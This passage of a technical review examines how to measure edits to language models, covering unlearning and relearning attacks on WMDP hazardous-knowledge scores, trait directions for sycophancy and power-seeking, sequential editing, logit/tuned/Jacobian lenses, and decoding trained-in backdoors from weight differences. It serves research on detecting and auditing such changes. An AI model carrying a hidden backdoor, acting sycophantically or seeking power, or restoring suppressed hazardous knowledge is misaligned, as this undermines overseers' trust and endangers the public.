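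MCU's benefit seems to depend on removing the leading directions. Removing the mean and the top 31 components gave a score of 31.6% after relearning, compared with 37.2% without any removal. Removing 32 middle-ranked components (36.9%) or 32 random directions (37.6%) made little difference. On WMDP-Cyber, removing the mean and a single component gave most of the benefit (32.4%). On the biology set, the same choice made the model less robust than removing nothing (36.7% against 29.7%), but removing two more components brought the score down to 24.3%. Such a large swing between similar settings suggests that differences of a few points in these experiments deserve little weight.

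A further experiment used a stronger attacker, who has the original model and trains the unlearned model's MLP activations to match the original ones. After gradient ascent, this restored the score from 25.2% to 58.6%, slightly above the original. After MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, it raised the score only from 25.8% to 28.7%. Gradient ascent had evidently left the knowledge within easy reach. The result for MCU is consistent with removal, but doesn't prove it, because by the group's own formula low-variance changes simply take longer to reverse. (They argue separately that the training signal along these components mostly averages out, so that even a long attack on related data would fail.)

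### Undoing changes without undoing forgetting

A fixed basis can also measure the damage that unlearning does to everything else. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Change Is Necessary*, looked for changes that an unlearned model could give up without regaining the forgotten material. They call such changes recoverable drift. Instead of principal components of the forget set, they used a fixed subspace chosen for its importance to the material the model should keep, and measured

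displacement = 100 × √( mean ‖P(h(edited) − h(original))‖² / mean ‖P h(original)‖² )

where P projects onto the subspace and the means run over text unrelated to the forget set. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

In the worked case, with the first two axes as the subspace, the displacement is 100 × 3/√17, or about 73. The captured share for the same edit was 69%. Unlike the captured share, displacement can exceed 100, because it compares the movement with the size of the original activation.

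The displacement also depends on the mean activation, because the formula doesn't subtract it. If every activation in the worked case had an extra 10 on the second axis, the same edit would have a displacement of about 26. This dependence on the mean makes values from different layers hard to compare.

Chen and colleagues repaired copies of models saved at several points during unlearning. The repair trains each copy to produce outputs similar to the original model's on unrelated text, while keeping its support for the forgotten answers below a fixed threshold. This generally reduced displacement and left forgetting scores about the same.

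When the paper's own unlearning method was applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the repair stage raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 57.92% to 63.80%. This recovered more than half of the accuracy lost from the original model's 68.37%. Accuracy on WMDP, which tests the suppressed knowledge, hardly changed, going from 29.23% to 28.99%. Repair without the threshold raised MMLU accuracy to 64.84%, but it also raised WMDP accuracy to 44.62%. Pulling a model back towards the original on harmless text thus also restores some of the suppressed knowledge unless something, such as the threshold, prevents it.

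The threshold applies to the probabilities of answers, so a model could satisfy it by blocking the knowledge near the output while keeping it in earlier layers. Measuring displacement on unrelated text can't reveal this. Training that makes the model's outputs on unrelated text resemble the original's would also be expected to reduce displacement on that text. The evidence that some damage from unlearning is avoidable is fairly good, but it comes mainly from the test scores.

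### Trait directions in fine-tuned models

Principal components aren't labelled with concepts, so none of these unlearning measurements tracks a specific one. Work on fine-tuning has more often used labelled directions. *Persona Vectors* (2025), the best-known example, uses directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Each direction is the difference between the original model's mean activations on responses with and without the trait. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on many datasets, then measured how far each fine-tuned model's average activation at the end of the prompt had moved along the original directions.

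Movement along a trait's direction correlated with how strongly the fine-tuned models showed that trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97, which strongly supports reading trait changes from a fixed direction. However, movement along a different trait's direction also correlated with behaviour, with coefficients between 0.34 and 0.86, so a large movement along the sycophancy direction isn't specific evidence of sycophancy. The researchers designed many of the datasets to bring out the traits, so ordinary fine-tuning may produce smaller changes that are harder to read.

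Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, looked for side effects of more ordinary fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, some using worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and others using reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. Supervised fine-tuning changed scores on alignment benchmarks by an average of 4.96 percentage points, and reinforcement learning by 1.53.

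To see whether the internal representations changed too, they used contrasting prompts for seven concepts, including refusal, power-seeking and sycophancy. For each concept and model, they chose the layer where the two groups of prompts were easiest to separate and computed

distance ratio = ‖gap between the group means in the fine-tuned model‖ / ‖gap in the original model‖

A ratio below 1 indicates that the group means have moved closer together. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ratio for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. Across the fine-tuned models, changes in the ratio correlated with changes in behaviour for all seven concepts. The absolute correlation coefficients ranged from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking.

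This is not a fixed-direction readout, although it looks like one. Elcock and colleagues measured both group means again in each fine-tuned model and compared only the length of the gap. A pure rotation therefore leaves the ratio at 1, although it shrinks the projection onto the original direction:

remaining gap along the original direction = distance ratio × cosine of the angle of rotation

If the ratio were 0.9 and the rotation 60 degrees, the gap measured along a fixed direction would be 45% of the original, and most of the loss would come from the rotation. Reporting the ratio alongside the fixed projection would show this.

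The ratio also doesn't account for the spread within each group. If fine-tuning shrinks all activations by 10%, the ratio falls to 0.9, but a probe can separate the groups as well as before. A lower ratio alone therefore can't establish weaker internal separation, which is how Elcock and colleagues interpret it.

The correlations are positive for refusal and negative for sycophancy and power-seeking, and this difference is hard to interpret. The researchers suggest that the extracted direction may represent the absence of the behaviour, but that can't explain the difference, because a distance has no sign and stays the same when the two groups are swapped. We therefore couldn't tell from a lower ratio for a new concept whether the model's behaviour had improved or deteriorated.

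The coefficients also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The reported confidence intervals imply about 20 fine-tuned models per concept, many of which share a starting model or a training task, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Some behaviours, such as sycophancy on certain models, changed early in training and partly recovered later, while the activations kept moving away from those of the original model. Total distance from the original model is therefore a poor guide to whether behaviour has returned to normal.

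### Statistics computed once and edits made in sequence

So far, the fixed basis has been a way to observe an edit. It can also be part of the edit itself. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, compute statistics from a trained model once and use them to remove any combination of concepts. ("Engram" is a term from neuroscience for the physical trace of a memory.)

For each weight matrix W, they look for a part W⁺ that handles the concept and nothing else. On inputs from text about the concept, W⁺ should give the same output as W. On other inputs it should give zero. If the columns of X⁺ and X⁻ are the matrix's inputs on the two kinds of text, this amounts to minimising

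‖(W⁺ − W)X⁺‖² + ‖W⁺X⁻‖²

and setting the derivative to zero gives

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

Here Σ⁺ is X⁺ multiplied by its own transpose, Σ⁻ is the same for X⁻, and † denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse where one exists. (The original derivation concerns the change in W during training. Kwon and colleagues replace this change with W itself, on the assumption that the random starting weights contribute little.)

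Everything to the right of W filters the inputs. Suppose the inputs along some direction have a total squared size of 9 on concept text and 1 on other text. The filter then keeps 9/(9 + 1) of that direction, so W⁺ contains 90% of the matrix's response to it. If the two totals are equal, W⁺ contains half of the response. Subtracting W⁺ therefore also damages the response to other text wherever the inputs overlap.

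The edited matrix is W − αW⁺, where α sets the strength of the edit. To remove several concepts, Kwon and colleagues subtract the sum of the concepts' parts. The order of removal can't matter, because all the parts come from the original model. In tests on an image classifier, removing one class sharply reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others largely intact.

In practice, requests to delete information arrive one at a time, and a developer may prefer to extract each new edit from the current model, which already includes the earlier edits. In *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, Schessl (2026) tested whether this gives the same result as extracting every edit from the original model. He used each method to remove three facts in turn: that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that the Colosseum is in Rome, and that the pancreas produces insulin. He used the public code from *AI Engram*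 and an edit strength of 0.6, the value Kwon and colleagues had selected for a language model benchmark.

In a separate test, he always recomputed the edits but reversed the order of two removals. One pair was the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, both in Paris. The other was the Eiffel Tower and the creator of the programming language Python. The table gives the distance between the weights from the two orders as a percentage of the size of the edit.

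| Model | Extracted once or re-extracted | Order reversed, Eiffel Tower and Louvre | Order reversed, Eiffel Tower and Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 64% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 61% | 81% | 68% |

If the two versions of an edit were equally large, a distance of 61–71% would correspond to an angle of roughly 36 to 42 degrees between them. The two versions have much in common but are clearly different edits.

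Simple algebra predicts some of this difference, even if the inputs to a matrix never change. Write the filters for two concepts as A and B. Edits extracted once leave W(I − αA − αB), where I is the identity matrix. A re-extracted edit acts on weights that the first edit has already reduced, so it leaves

W(I − αA)(I − αB) = W(I − αA − αB + α²AB)

Suppose both filters are 0.5 along some direction and α is 0.6. Edits extracted once reduce the response to 0.4 of its original size, while re-extracted edits reduce it to 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. The difference is 0.09, or 15% of the 0.6 reduction from edits extracted once. The extra term also explains why order can matter, since the matrix products AB and BA usually differ. If two concepts use entirely separate inputs, AB is zero and the extra term disappears, which fits the smaller order effect for the less related pair.

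The other source of the difference is that editing one layer changes the inputs to the layers above it, which changes the filters. Schessl measured this for facts he never edited. In Qwen2-0.5B, the input statistics for text about the Louvre differed from the originals by 124% of their original size after the first edit and by 245% after the last. The statistics drifted further with every edit, for every unedited fact in all three models. Principal components come from similar statistics, so a basis fitted before the first edit might describe even unrelated concepts poorly after the third.

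His experiment doesn't separate the two causes. The term α²AB shrinks faster than the edit as α decreases, so repeating the test with weaker edits would show how much of the gap comes from that term. He acknowledges that he tested only one strength.

### Do erased facts return?

Schessl also found that erased facts partly returned when he edited other ones. He measured the average negative log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, where 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of 95% per token. In Qwen2-0.5B, the value for the Eiffel Tower fact rose from 0.05 to 8.91 when he erased it. It then fell to 5.21 when he erased the Colosseum fact and to 4.85 when he erased the insulin fact. In Qwen3-0.6B, it fell from 13.20 to 9.88. It hardly changed in TinyLlama, which had given the correct answer a low probability even before the edits.

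The return looks modest when converted into probabilities. In Qwen2-0.5B, the typical probability per token rose from about 0.01% to 0.8%, compared with 95% originally. Schessl concludes that developers who have verified a deletion must verify it again after every later edit. That seems sensible, but his results don't show a model answering "Paris" again.

The fall in Qwen3-0.6B from 13.20 to 9.88 may reflect a general change in the model's predictions rather than a return of the fact. If the model gave all of its roughly 150,000 tokens the same probability, the value would be about 11.9. An edit that damaged the model and made its predictions more random could therefore bring the value down towards 11.9, but reaching 9.88 would require some further change. Comparing "Paris" with a wrong answer such as "Rome" would help to distinguish the two explanations.

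Editing order had a larger effect on some facts that the edits did not target. Removing the Eiffel Tower and Louvre facts from Qwen3-0.6B left the Colosseum fact with a loss of 0.85 (a typical probability of 43%) in one order and 6.50 (about 0.15%) in the other.

These results come from three small models, six facts and one main sequence of edits. The calculations are deterministic, so the numbers are exactly reproducible, but Schessl didn't vary the prompts to see how much the results depend on them. The same edit strength produced a much larger change in Qwen2-0.5B than in the other two models, and the damage in that model spread widely. For example, the value for the text about insulin rose from 2.2 to 15.2 after the removal of the Colosseum. The finding that recomputed edits differ from precomputed ones is secure, partly because it follows from the algebra, but the sizes of the effects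 could be quite different in a larger model.

### Thousands of edits compared with the original weights

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a much longer sequence of edits. They used MEMIT to make 2,000 factual edits to LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100, and compared the edited weights with the original ones after each round. Their reference directions were the singular vectors of an MLP weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into channels. Each channel takes the part of the input that lies along one direction, multiplies it by a singular value and writes the result along one output direction.

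When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest channels, which made up 5% of the total strength, the model still kept about 63% of its performance on a set of language understanding tasks. Random disturbances to strong channels also did much more damage than equally large disturbances to weak ones.

During the 2,000 edits, the success of new edits and the model's general performance held up at first, deteriorated quickly after round 10, and had almost completely collapsed by round 20. The leading singular vectors gradually turned away from their original directions and were nearly at right angles to them by the end. A second measure, which compared the strongest parts of the original and edited matrices as a whole, stayed near its initial value in the early rounds and fell sharply only after about round 15. The model's performance had already been deteriorating for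 several rounds by then, so a developer couldn't rely on this measure as an early warning.

A right angle between the old and new leading vectors doesn't prove that the edits destroyed the original channel. Suppose a matrix has two channels with strengths 3 and 1, and the edits add 5 to the weaker one. The strengths are now 3 and 6, so the new leading vector is at a right angle to the old one, although the original channel is unchanged. Refitted principal components are affected in the same way when two of them change places. Projecting the edited matrix onto the original channels would avoid this problem.

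The comparison also concerns weights, whereas activations depend on the inputs too. A channel that was strong in the original matrix contributes little variance to the activations if the inputs rarely point along it. The results therefore can't be combined directly with the activation components of Xiao and colleagues, even though both groups recommend steering edits away from the leading directions.

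Zhang and colleagues put that recommendation into practice with a filter called REVIVE. It expresses each update in terms of the original singular vectors and removes every component that reads from or writes to a leading direction. With this filter, MEMIT still had an efficacy score of 83.45% after 10,000 edits to LLaMA3-8B on a question-answering benchmark, while unfiltered MEMIT degraded rapidly. This result is stronger evidence than the rotation that the leading directions matter, because it comes from an intervention. But the filter also makes each update smaller, which might slow the collapse regardless of which directions are removed.

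## Reading intermediate predictions with the logit lens

Coordinates on a fixed basis show how far an edit moved an activation, but most of the directions in such a basis have no name. The logit lens gives words instead, by applying the model's own output step to the activation h from any layer, as if no layers remained:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the model's final normalisation and W_U is its unembedding matrix. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at any layer and position, without any training or labelled prompts.

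The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced the method on GPT-2. The earliest layers often gave nonsense or simple guesses of the right part of speech, and the guesses then improved, often coming close to the final distribution long before the last layer. They could also change late. After the words "model with 175", the top guess was "million" for a while, although the model finally predicted a comma. (The text continued with "billion".)

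### Why intermediate layers decode at all

The method works because layers add to the residual stream. If h_L is the vector after the last layer and u is the unembedding row for some token, then, leaving normalisation aside,

u · h_L = u · hₗ + u · (everything the later layers add)

The logit lens computes the first term on the right, which is a subtotal of the token's final score. The subtotal is exact, but it can be far from the final score if the later layers add a lot.

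nostalgebraist offers two reasons why the subtotals are so often sensible. A layer that adds to its input can easily leave most of it alone, which tends to keep the same directions in use from layer to layer. Training also usually penalises large weights, and this favours many small changes over one big change. But neither reason guarantees anything. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same answers, and the logit lens would then return nonsense.

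### Drawing a trace

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual logit lens plot as a grid of layers and token positions. Each cell contains the most probable token and is coloured by one number, such as that token's probability or rank. The grid is good for exploring, but showing only the top token can hide the one we care about. In one example from the paper, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at "Tower" in layer 20. Copying that activation into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

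To study an edit, it is better to choose in advance which tokens to track. The obvious ones are the old answer, the new answer and a control that the edit should not affect. We then run the same prompt through the original and edited models and plot each token's probability or rank at every layer and position.

Suppose activations have two numbers, there is no normalisation, and the vocabulary is "Paris" with row (1, 0), "Rome" with row (0, 1) and "the" with row (−1, −1). In a model edited to say "Rome", we find:

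| Layer | Activation | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (2, 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 |
| Final | (1, 3) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.001 |

Probabilities alone can't distinguish suppressing one answer from promoting another, so it helps to plot the scores as well. Here, the middle layer seems to still favour the old answer and later layers seem to override it, but the probabilities don't show how. If the final activation were (2, 4), the probabilities for Paris and Rome would be unchanged, but the later layers would have raised the score of "Rome" without lowering the score of "Paris".

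The pattern also doesn't prove that the edit left the middle layer unaffected. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.99 at the same layer, the edit has already weakened that prediction there. Unedited models can also change their predictions in late layers, as the example of "million" shows. And we can't tell from the trace whether the later layers use the middle layer's prediction of "Paris".

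If we normalise each activation by dividing it by the root mean square of its two entries, "Paris" gets 0.64 at the middle layer and 0.28 at the final one. The tokens stay in the same order because all the scores are divided by the same positive number. Ranks are thus less sensitive than probabilities to differences in the length of activations. They are also more useful in early layers, where a token can climb from 20,000th place to 200th while its probability stays near zero. But ranks don't show how large the gap between two neighbouring tokens is.

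Logit lens results depend on the token position as much as on the layer. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence that used the word "plasma" and then repeated its own opening, making "plasma" the obvious next word. At the last position, "plasma" ranked poorly until the final few layers. Its rank stayed high through many layers at the position where it had first appeared, which a trace of only the last position would have missed.

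### Whose output matrix to use after an edit

After an edit, we can decode intermediate activations with the normalisation and unembedding matrix of either the edited model or the original. ROME and MEMIT change only MLP matrices, so the two decoders are identical. Full fine-tuning can change both parts of the decoder. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so training that changes the input embeddings also changes the decoder.

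The edited model's own decoder tells us what this model would predict if it stopped at this layer. The original's decoder tells us how far the activation still points along the directions that used to stand for these words. The second is a fixed-basis readout like those in the previous sections, with the rows of the unembedding matrix as the directions. (These directions aren't at right angles, so the captured share doesn't apply to them.)

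Suppose unlearning leaves the middle activation at (2, 1) but changes the output matrix's row for "Paris" from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The edited model's decoder gives "Paris" a probability of 0.05, while the original's still gives it 0.73. Someone who used only the edited model's decoder would wrongly conclude that the middle layer had lost the concept, while the original's decoder alone would not reveal that the edited model is now unlikely to output "Paris". Comparing the two shows that the change is in the output matrix. However, if fine-tuning had rotated the activations and the rows together, the original's decoder would show a loss even though the model's predictions were the same.

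The edited model's own decoder is the right one for claims about what that model is about to output. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used the original model's decoder for a different question. They trained backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on) into Qwen3.5-4B and wanted to know what the training had added. They extracted directions from the differences between the original and backdoored models' weights or activations and decoded them into words.

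Decoding a difference between activations makes sense because scores are linear without normalisation. If an edit changes a final activation from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the difference is (−2, 2). Decoding it gives scores of −2 for "Paris", 2 for "Rome" and 0 for "the", which is exactly how much the edit changed each score. With normalisation, this is only approximately true.

### When middle layers use other directions

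The logit lens assumes that a middle layer already represents words along the directions the output layer uses. If the layer doesn't, the lens reads it along the wrong directions, even in an unedited model.

Suppose the middle activation is (−1, 2) and the later layers rotate every vector clockwise by 90 degrees. The final activation is then (2, 1), and the model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.73. The logit lens gives "Rome" 0.91 and "Paris" 0.05 at the middle layer, even though the activation there already contained all the information needed to produce "Paris", and "Rome" was never the model's leading answer.

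Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the text, is unreliable in early layers, and fails altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT, as Petrowitsch and colleagues report. Two corrections add a translation between the middle layer and the output step.

#### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which learns one affine map (a matrix and an added vector) for each layer:

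tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Aₗh + bₗ))

Training adjusts Aₗ and bₗ until the result matches the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the rotation example, Aₗ could learn the rotation and the lens would correctly give "Paris".

Training a tuned lens rewards any accurate prediction of the final answer, even one that ignores what the layer currently represents. In the first worked case, the activation went from (2, 1) to (1, 3). If the later layers add (−1, 2) to every activation they receive, the best tuned lens learns to add (−1, 2) as well. It then gives "Rome" a probability of 0.88 at the middle layer, and the preference for "Paris" disappears from the trace. This error is especially serious when the goal is to find a suppressed answer.

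Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed that the tuned lens can skip an intermediate step and show the final answer instead. One prompt required Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out "Mars" before answering "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it produced fragments such as "vah". On six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the logit lens recovered that step better than the tuned lens did.

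They also found that the matrix Aₗ had almost no effect in roughly the first third of the layers. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens there came from bₗ, which is the same for every prompt. An early-layer prediction from a tuned lens may therefore contain very little information about the activation it supposedly decodes. Still, the tuned lens was the best of the methods at predicting the model's output at every depth, which is what it is trained to do. The tests of intermediate steps also suit the competing lens that Gurnee and colleagues designed.

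Scores obtained by skipping ahead can still contain other information. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a picture contained a certain object. They then trained probes on the tuned-lens scores of just two tokens across the layers. Those scores retained much of the residual stream's information about the picture, including details the researchers hadn't asked the models about. A trace may therefore contain information about a word even when that word doesn't appear at the top.

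#### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues' own correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what small changes to an activation do to the final layer. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. The entry in row i and column j is how much the i-th number in the final vector changes for each unit of a tiny change to the j-th number in the middle one. They average this matrix over many texts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

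J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jₗh))

The average is over positions t, all positions t′ ≥ t, and 1,000 prompts of general text. The logit lens is the special case where Jₗ is the identity matrix.

In the rotation example, the Jacobian is the rotation, so the J-lens correctly decodes the middle activation as "Paris". The J-lens and the tuned lens give different results in the constant-addition example. Adding (−1, 2) to every vector doesn't change any slope, so the Jacobian is the identity and the J-lens gives "Paris" 0.73, while the tuned lens gives "Rome" 0.88. The J-lens translates the activation without including what the later layers would add regardless of the activation.

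Gurnee and colleagues found that the J-lens recovered intermediate steps better than the other two lenses on all six sets of prompts. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on four. On prompts that needed several steps, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate word from the activations changed the model's predictions about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. But the J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the final output, so it is a poor choice for finding the layer at which a model's answer settles.

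Averaging can make the J-lens inaccurate. If the later layers rotated activations in half of all contexts and left them unchanged in the other half, the average Jacobian would send (−1, 2) to (0.5, 1.5). The J-lens would give "Rome" 0.72 and "Paris" 0.26, which is wrong for both kinds of context. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the J-lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those whose effects grow through the layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the J-lens as an average over expected future outputs, dominated by the near future. A concept that matters only in unusual contexts, or much later in the text, could easily be missing from the readout.

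The J-lens also seems to read only a small part of a concept's representation. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept from the model's activations and approximated it with 16 J-lens directions, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. But this part had more effect on the model's answers than the rest of the vector. Swapping one concept for another within it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for an equally large swap in the rest. An edit could therefore change most of a concept's representation without changing its J-lens reading.

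Choosing a decoder after an edit is also harder here. Jₗ and a tuned lens's learned map both depend on every layer above l, so even a ROME edit can change a lens refitted on the edited model. Using the original model's Jₗ keeps the comparison fixed, but it reflects the original later layers, which the edit may have changed. Refitting takes little compute for a small model, since Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 prompts to beat the other two lenses, and reporting results with both the original and refitted lenses would show whether the choice matters.

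#### The J++ refinement

Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, which Petrowitsch and colleagues describe and use, is designed to reduce the damage from averaging. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, computes an average Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. The weights come from tasks with a known intermediate step, such as naming the number of chambers in the organ that pumps blood. The method also computes the slopes differently, to stop noise from building up across layers. The result is still one matrix per layer, so applying it takes no more compute than applying the J-lens.

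In the backdoor experiments, Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded directions from weight differences with each lens of the original model. The J++-lens ranked a word naming the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and it placed such a word in the top ten in 11 of them. The ordinary J-lens usually improved the ranking within single layers but rarely improved the combined ranking across all layers, because it promoted the same unrelated words in many layers. For directions from activation differences, both the J-lens and the J++-lens gave mixed results.

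Some of the apparent successes need cautious interpretation. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, which showed that the refusal words found for one backdoor were not evidence of the backdoor itself. Their scoring also requires knowing the right word in advance, and someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not know it.

### How much the choice of lens matters

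In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) provide the most direct comparison of the logit lens and the J-lens on an open model, the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B-it. They asked questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. They kept only the questions it answered correctly and, for each lens, recorded the first layer at which the state or country was among the top five words at the city's token.

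| Reading | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| State, at the US city's token | layer 7 | layer 22 |
| Country, at the world city's token | layer 15 | layer 24 |
| State, at the last token of the prompt (US) | layer 23 | layer 25 |

A researcher with only the logit lens could conclude that the model connects Dallas with Texas two thirds of the way through its layers, although the J-lens can decode the connection 15 layers earlier. A large gap is expected at the city's token because the logit lens reads the model's prediction for the next word, and the word after "Dallas" is rarely "Texas". The J-lens also counts effects on later positions. At the last token, where the model has to produce the answer, the two lenses nearly agree. In a separate test with questions that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the J-lens detected the final answer only one or two layers before the logit lens.

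Zahedi and colleagues also measured the angle between the two lenses' directions for the same word. The average cosine was 0.06 at layer 8 (about 87 degrees), 0.31 at layer 20 (about 72 degrees), 0.51 at layer 27 (about 59 degrees) and 0.79 at layer 33 (about 38 degrees). The two lenses therefore measure almost unrelated things in the lower layers.

The two kinds of direction suited different interventions. Adding a word's logit-lens direction to the last token's activation made the model say that word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards, depending on the task. The J-lens direction reached this rate only from layers 22–30. The residual stream evidently carries an added output direction to the last layer largely intact, which supports the original argument for the logit lens. J-lens directions worked better for changing what the model reasoned from. Replacing one state with another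 at the city's token, such as Texas with California, produced the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs with J-lens directions and 38% with logit-lens directions.

The same swap at the prompt's last token worked in at most 8% of US pairs, although both lenses could decode the US state there. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California" instead of the capital, "Sacramento". So the model did not use the decodable "Texas" at the last token to find the capital.

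The J-lens also missed some information. On tasks that asked for antonyms or French translations, it ranked the input word only about 200th at the word's own token in layer 4. Copying the whole activation from another prompt changed the answer in 80–88% of cases, so the information was there. Words with more dictionary senses ranked worse, which fits the argument about averaging. All these results come from one model and from short questions whose key words are single tokens, so the layer numbers may not hold for other models. However, a small pilot on a 1-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same split between the two directions.

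### Concepts without a token of their own

All of these lenses predict single tokens from the model's vocabulary, but many names take several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues note that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The usual workaround is to track the first token, but it may be an uninformative fragment, or the old and new answers may share it. If an edit changed an answer from "New York" to "New Delhi", a trace of "New" could stay flat even though the edit had worked.

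Gurnee and colleagues ran into the same limit when the J-lens gave only "black" in a transcript about blackmail, so they built a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had Claude write short passages that the word would naturally complete, and averaged the activations just before the missing word. They then subtracted the average for other words and rescaled the result to account for how activations normally vary. This lens decoded "blackmail" directly. Swapping its direction for Tchaikovsky with its direction for Beethoven also changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", while swapping the names' first tokens could not change the answer this way.

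The template lens needs a few hundred runs of the model for every word, and the researcher must choose the words beforehand. Like the tuned lens, it also sometimes skips ahead to the answer, probably because it too learns from the model's upcoming output. Broader concepts, such as virology or a habit of flattery, are even harder to trace because there is no single word or phrase that the model must produce for them. A trace can only follow a handful of related words, and the result depends on which ones the researcher picks.

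## What logit-lens traces show in edited models

Tracing an edited fact means following the old and new answers through the layers. Researchers have learned the most from prompts where the edit fails.

### Old answers that return

In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied what they call superficial editing, where an edit passes the standard tests but fails when the prompt brings up the old answer. In their example, an edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct completes "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, but goes back to Joe Biden if the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first.

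Xie and colleagues tried three prefixes: a short Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question that contains the old fact. With the Wikipedia summary, the model gave the old answer in 55% of cases after ROME, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit, a newer editing method. Without a prefix, all three methods made the new answer more probable than the old one in every case. The percentages don't measure how often edits fail in general, because the researchers built the test set from cases in which an edit had already reverted.

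The researchers patched single activations from a run with the prefix into a run without it to find where the old answer comes back. Patching at the last token of the subject ("States") had an effect mainly in the early layers, where it made the new answer less likely. Patching at the last token of the prompt had a larger effect, mainly in the later layers, where it made the old answer more likely than the new one.

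The logit lens suggests a different cause at each position. At the subject's last token, the prefix lowered the new answer's probability in roughly layers 5 to 15, but the old answer still ranked below the new one in the early layers. The prefix seems to suppress the new fact there without restoring the old one. At the end of the prompt, Xie and colleagues decoded the vectors that enter and leave each MLP and each attention module's output matrix. The old answer's probability fell from input to output in the MLPs but rose sharply across the output matrices of several late attention modules, such as the one in layer 27.

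An attention module has several heads, and each computes its own weighted mix of the vectors at earlier positions. Xie and colleagues decoded each head's output separately, then zeroed every head whose output gave the old answer a probability above 10%. The table shows the model's final probabilities on prefixed prompts.

| Model and editing method | Old answer, before → after | New answer, before → after |
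|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, ROME | 57.2% → 35.6% | 16.5% → 20.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 56.9% → 37.4% | 15.7% → 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ROME | 57.8% → 36.5% | 11.8% → 17.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 57.5% → 32.4% | 12.2% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, ROME | 55.7% → 40.0% | 14.0% → 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, MEMIT | 55.0% → 37.3% | 13.8% → 22.2% |

The old answer lost 16 to 25 points but stayed ahead of the new one every time, so these heads explain only part of the reversal. The results include no comparison with zeroing an equal number of other heads, but general damage is unlikely to explain the drop because it would probably have lowered the new answer's probability too.

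Xie and colleagues also split each head's output matrix into singular vectors and kept the 5% that most raised the old answer's probability under the logit lens. In one head of layer 27, decoding these vectors alone put the old answer among the top five words in 64% of cases and the new answer in 5%. The method partly guarantees this result because it selects vectors that promote the old answer. Removing the vectors from the model is a better test. In LLaMA3-8B-Instruct after ROME, removing the top 10% lowered the old answer's final probability from 61% to 49% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 23%.

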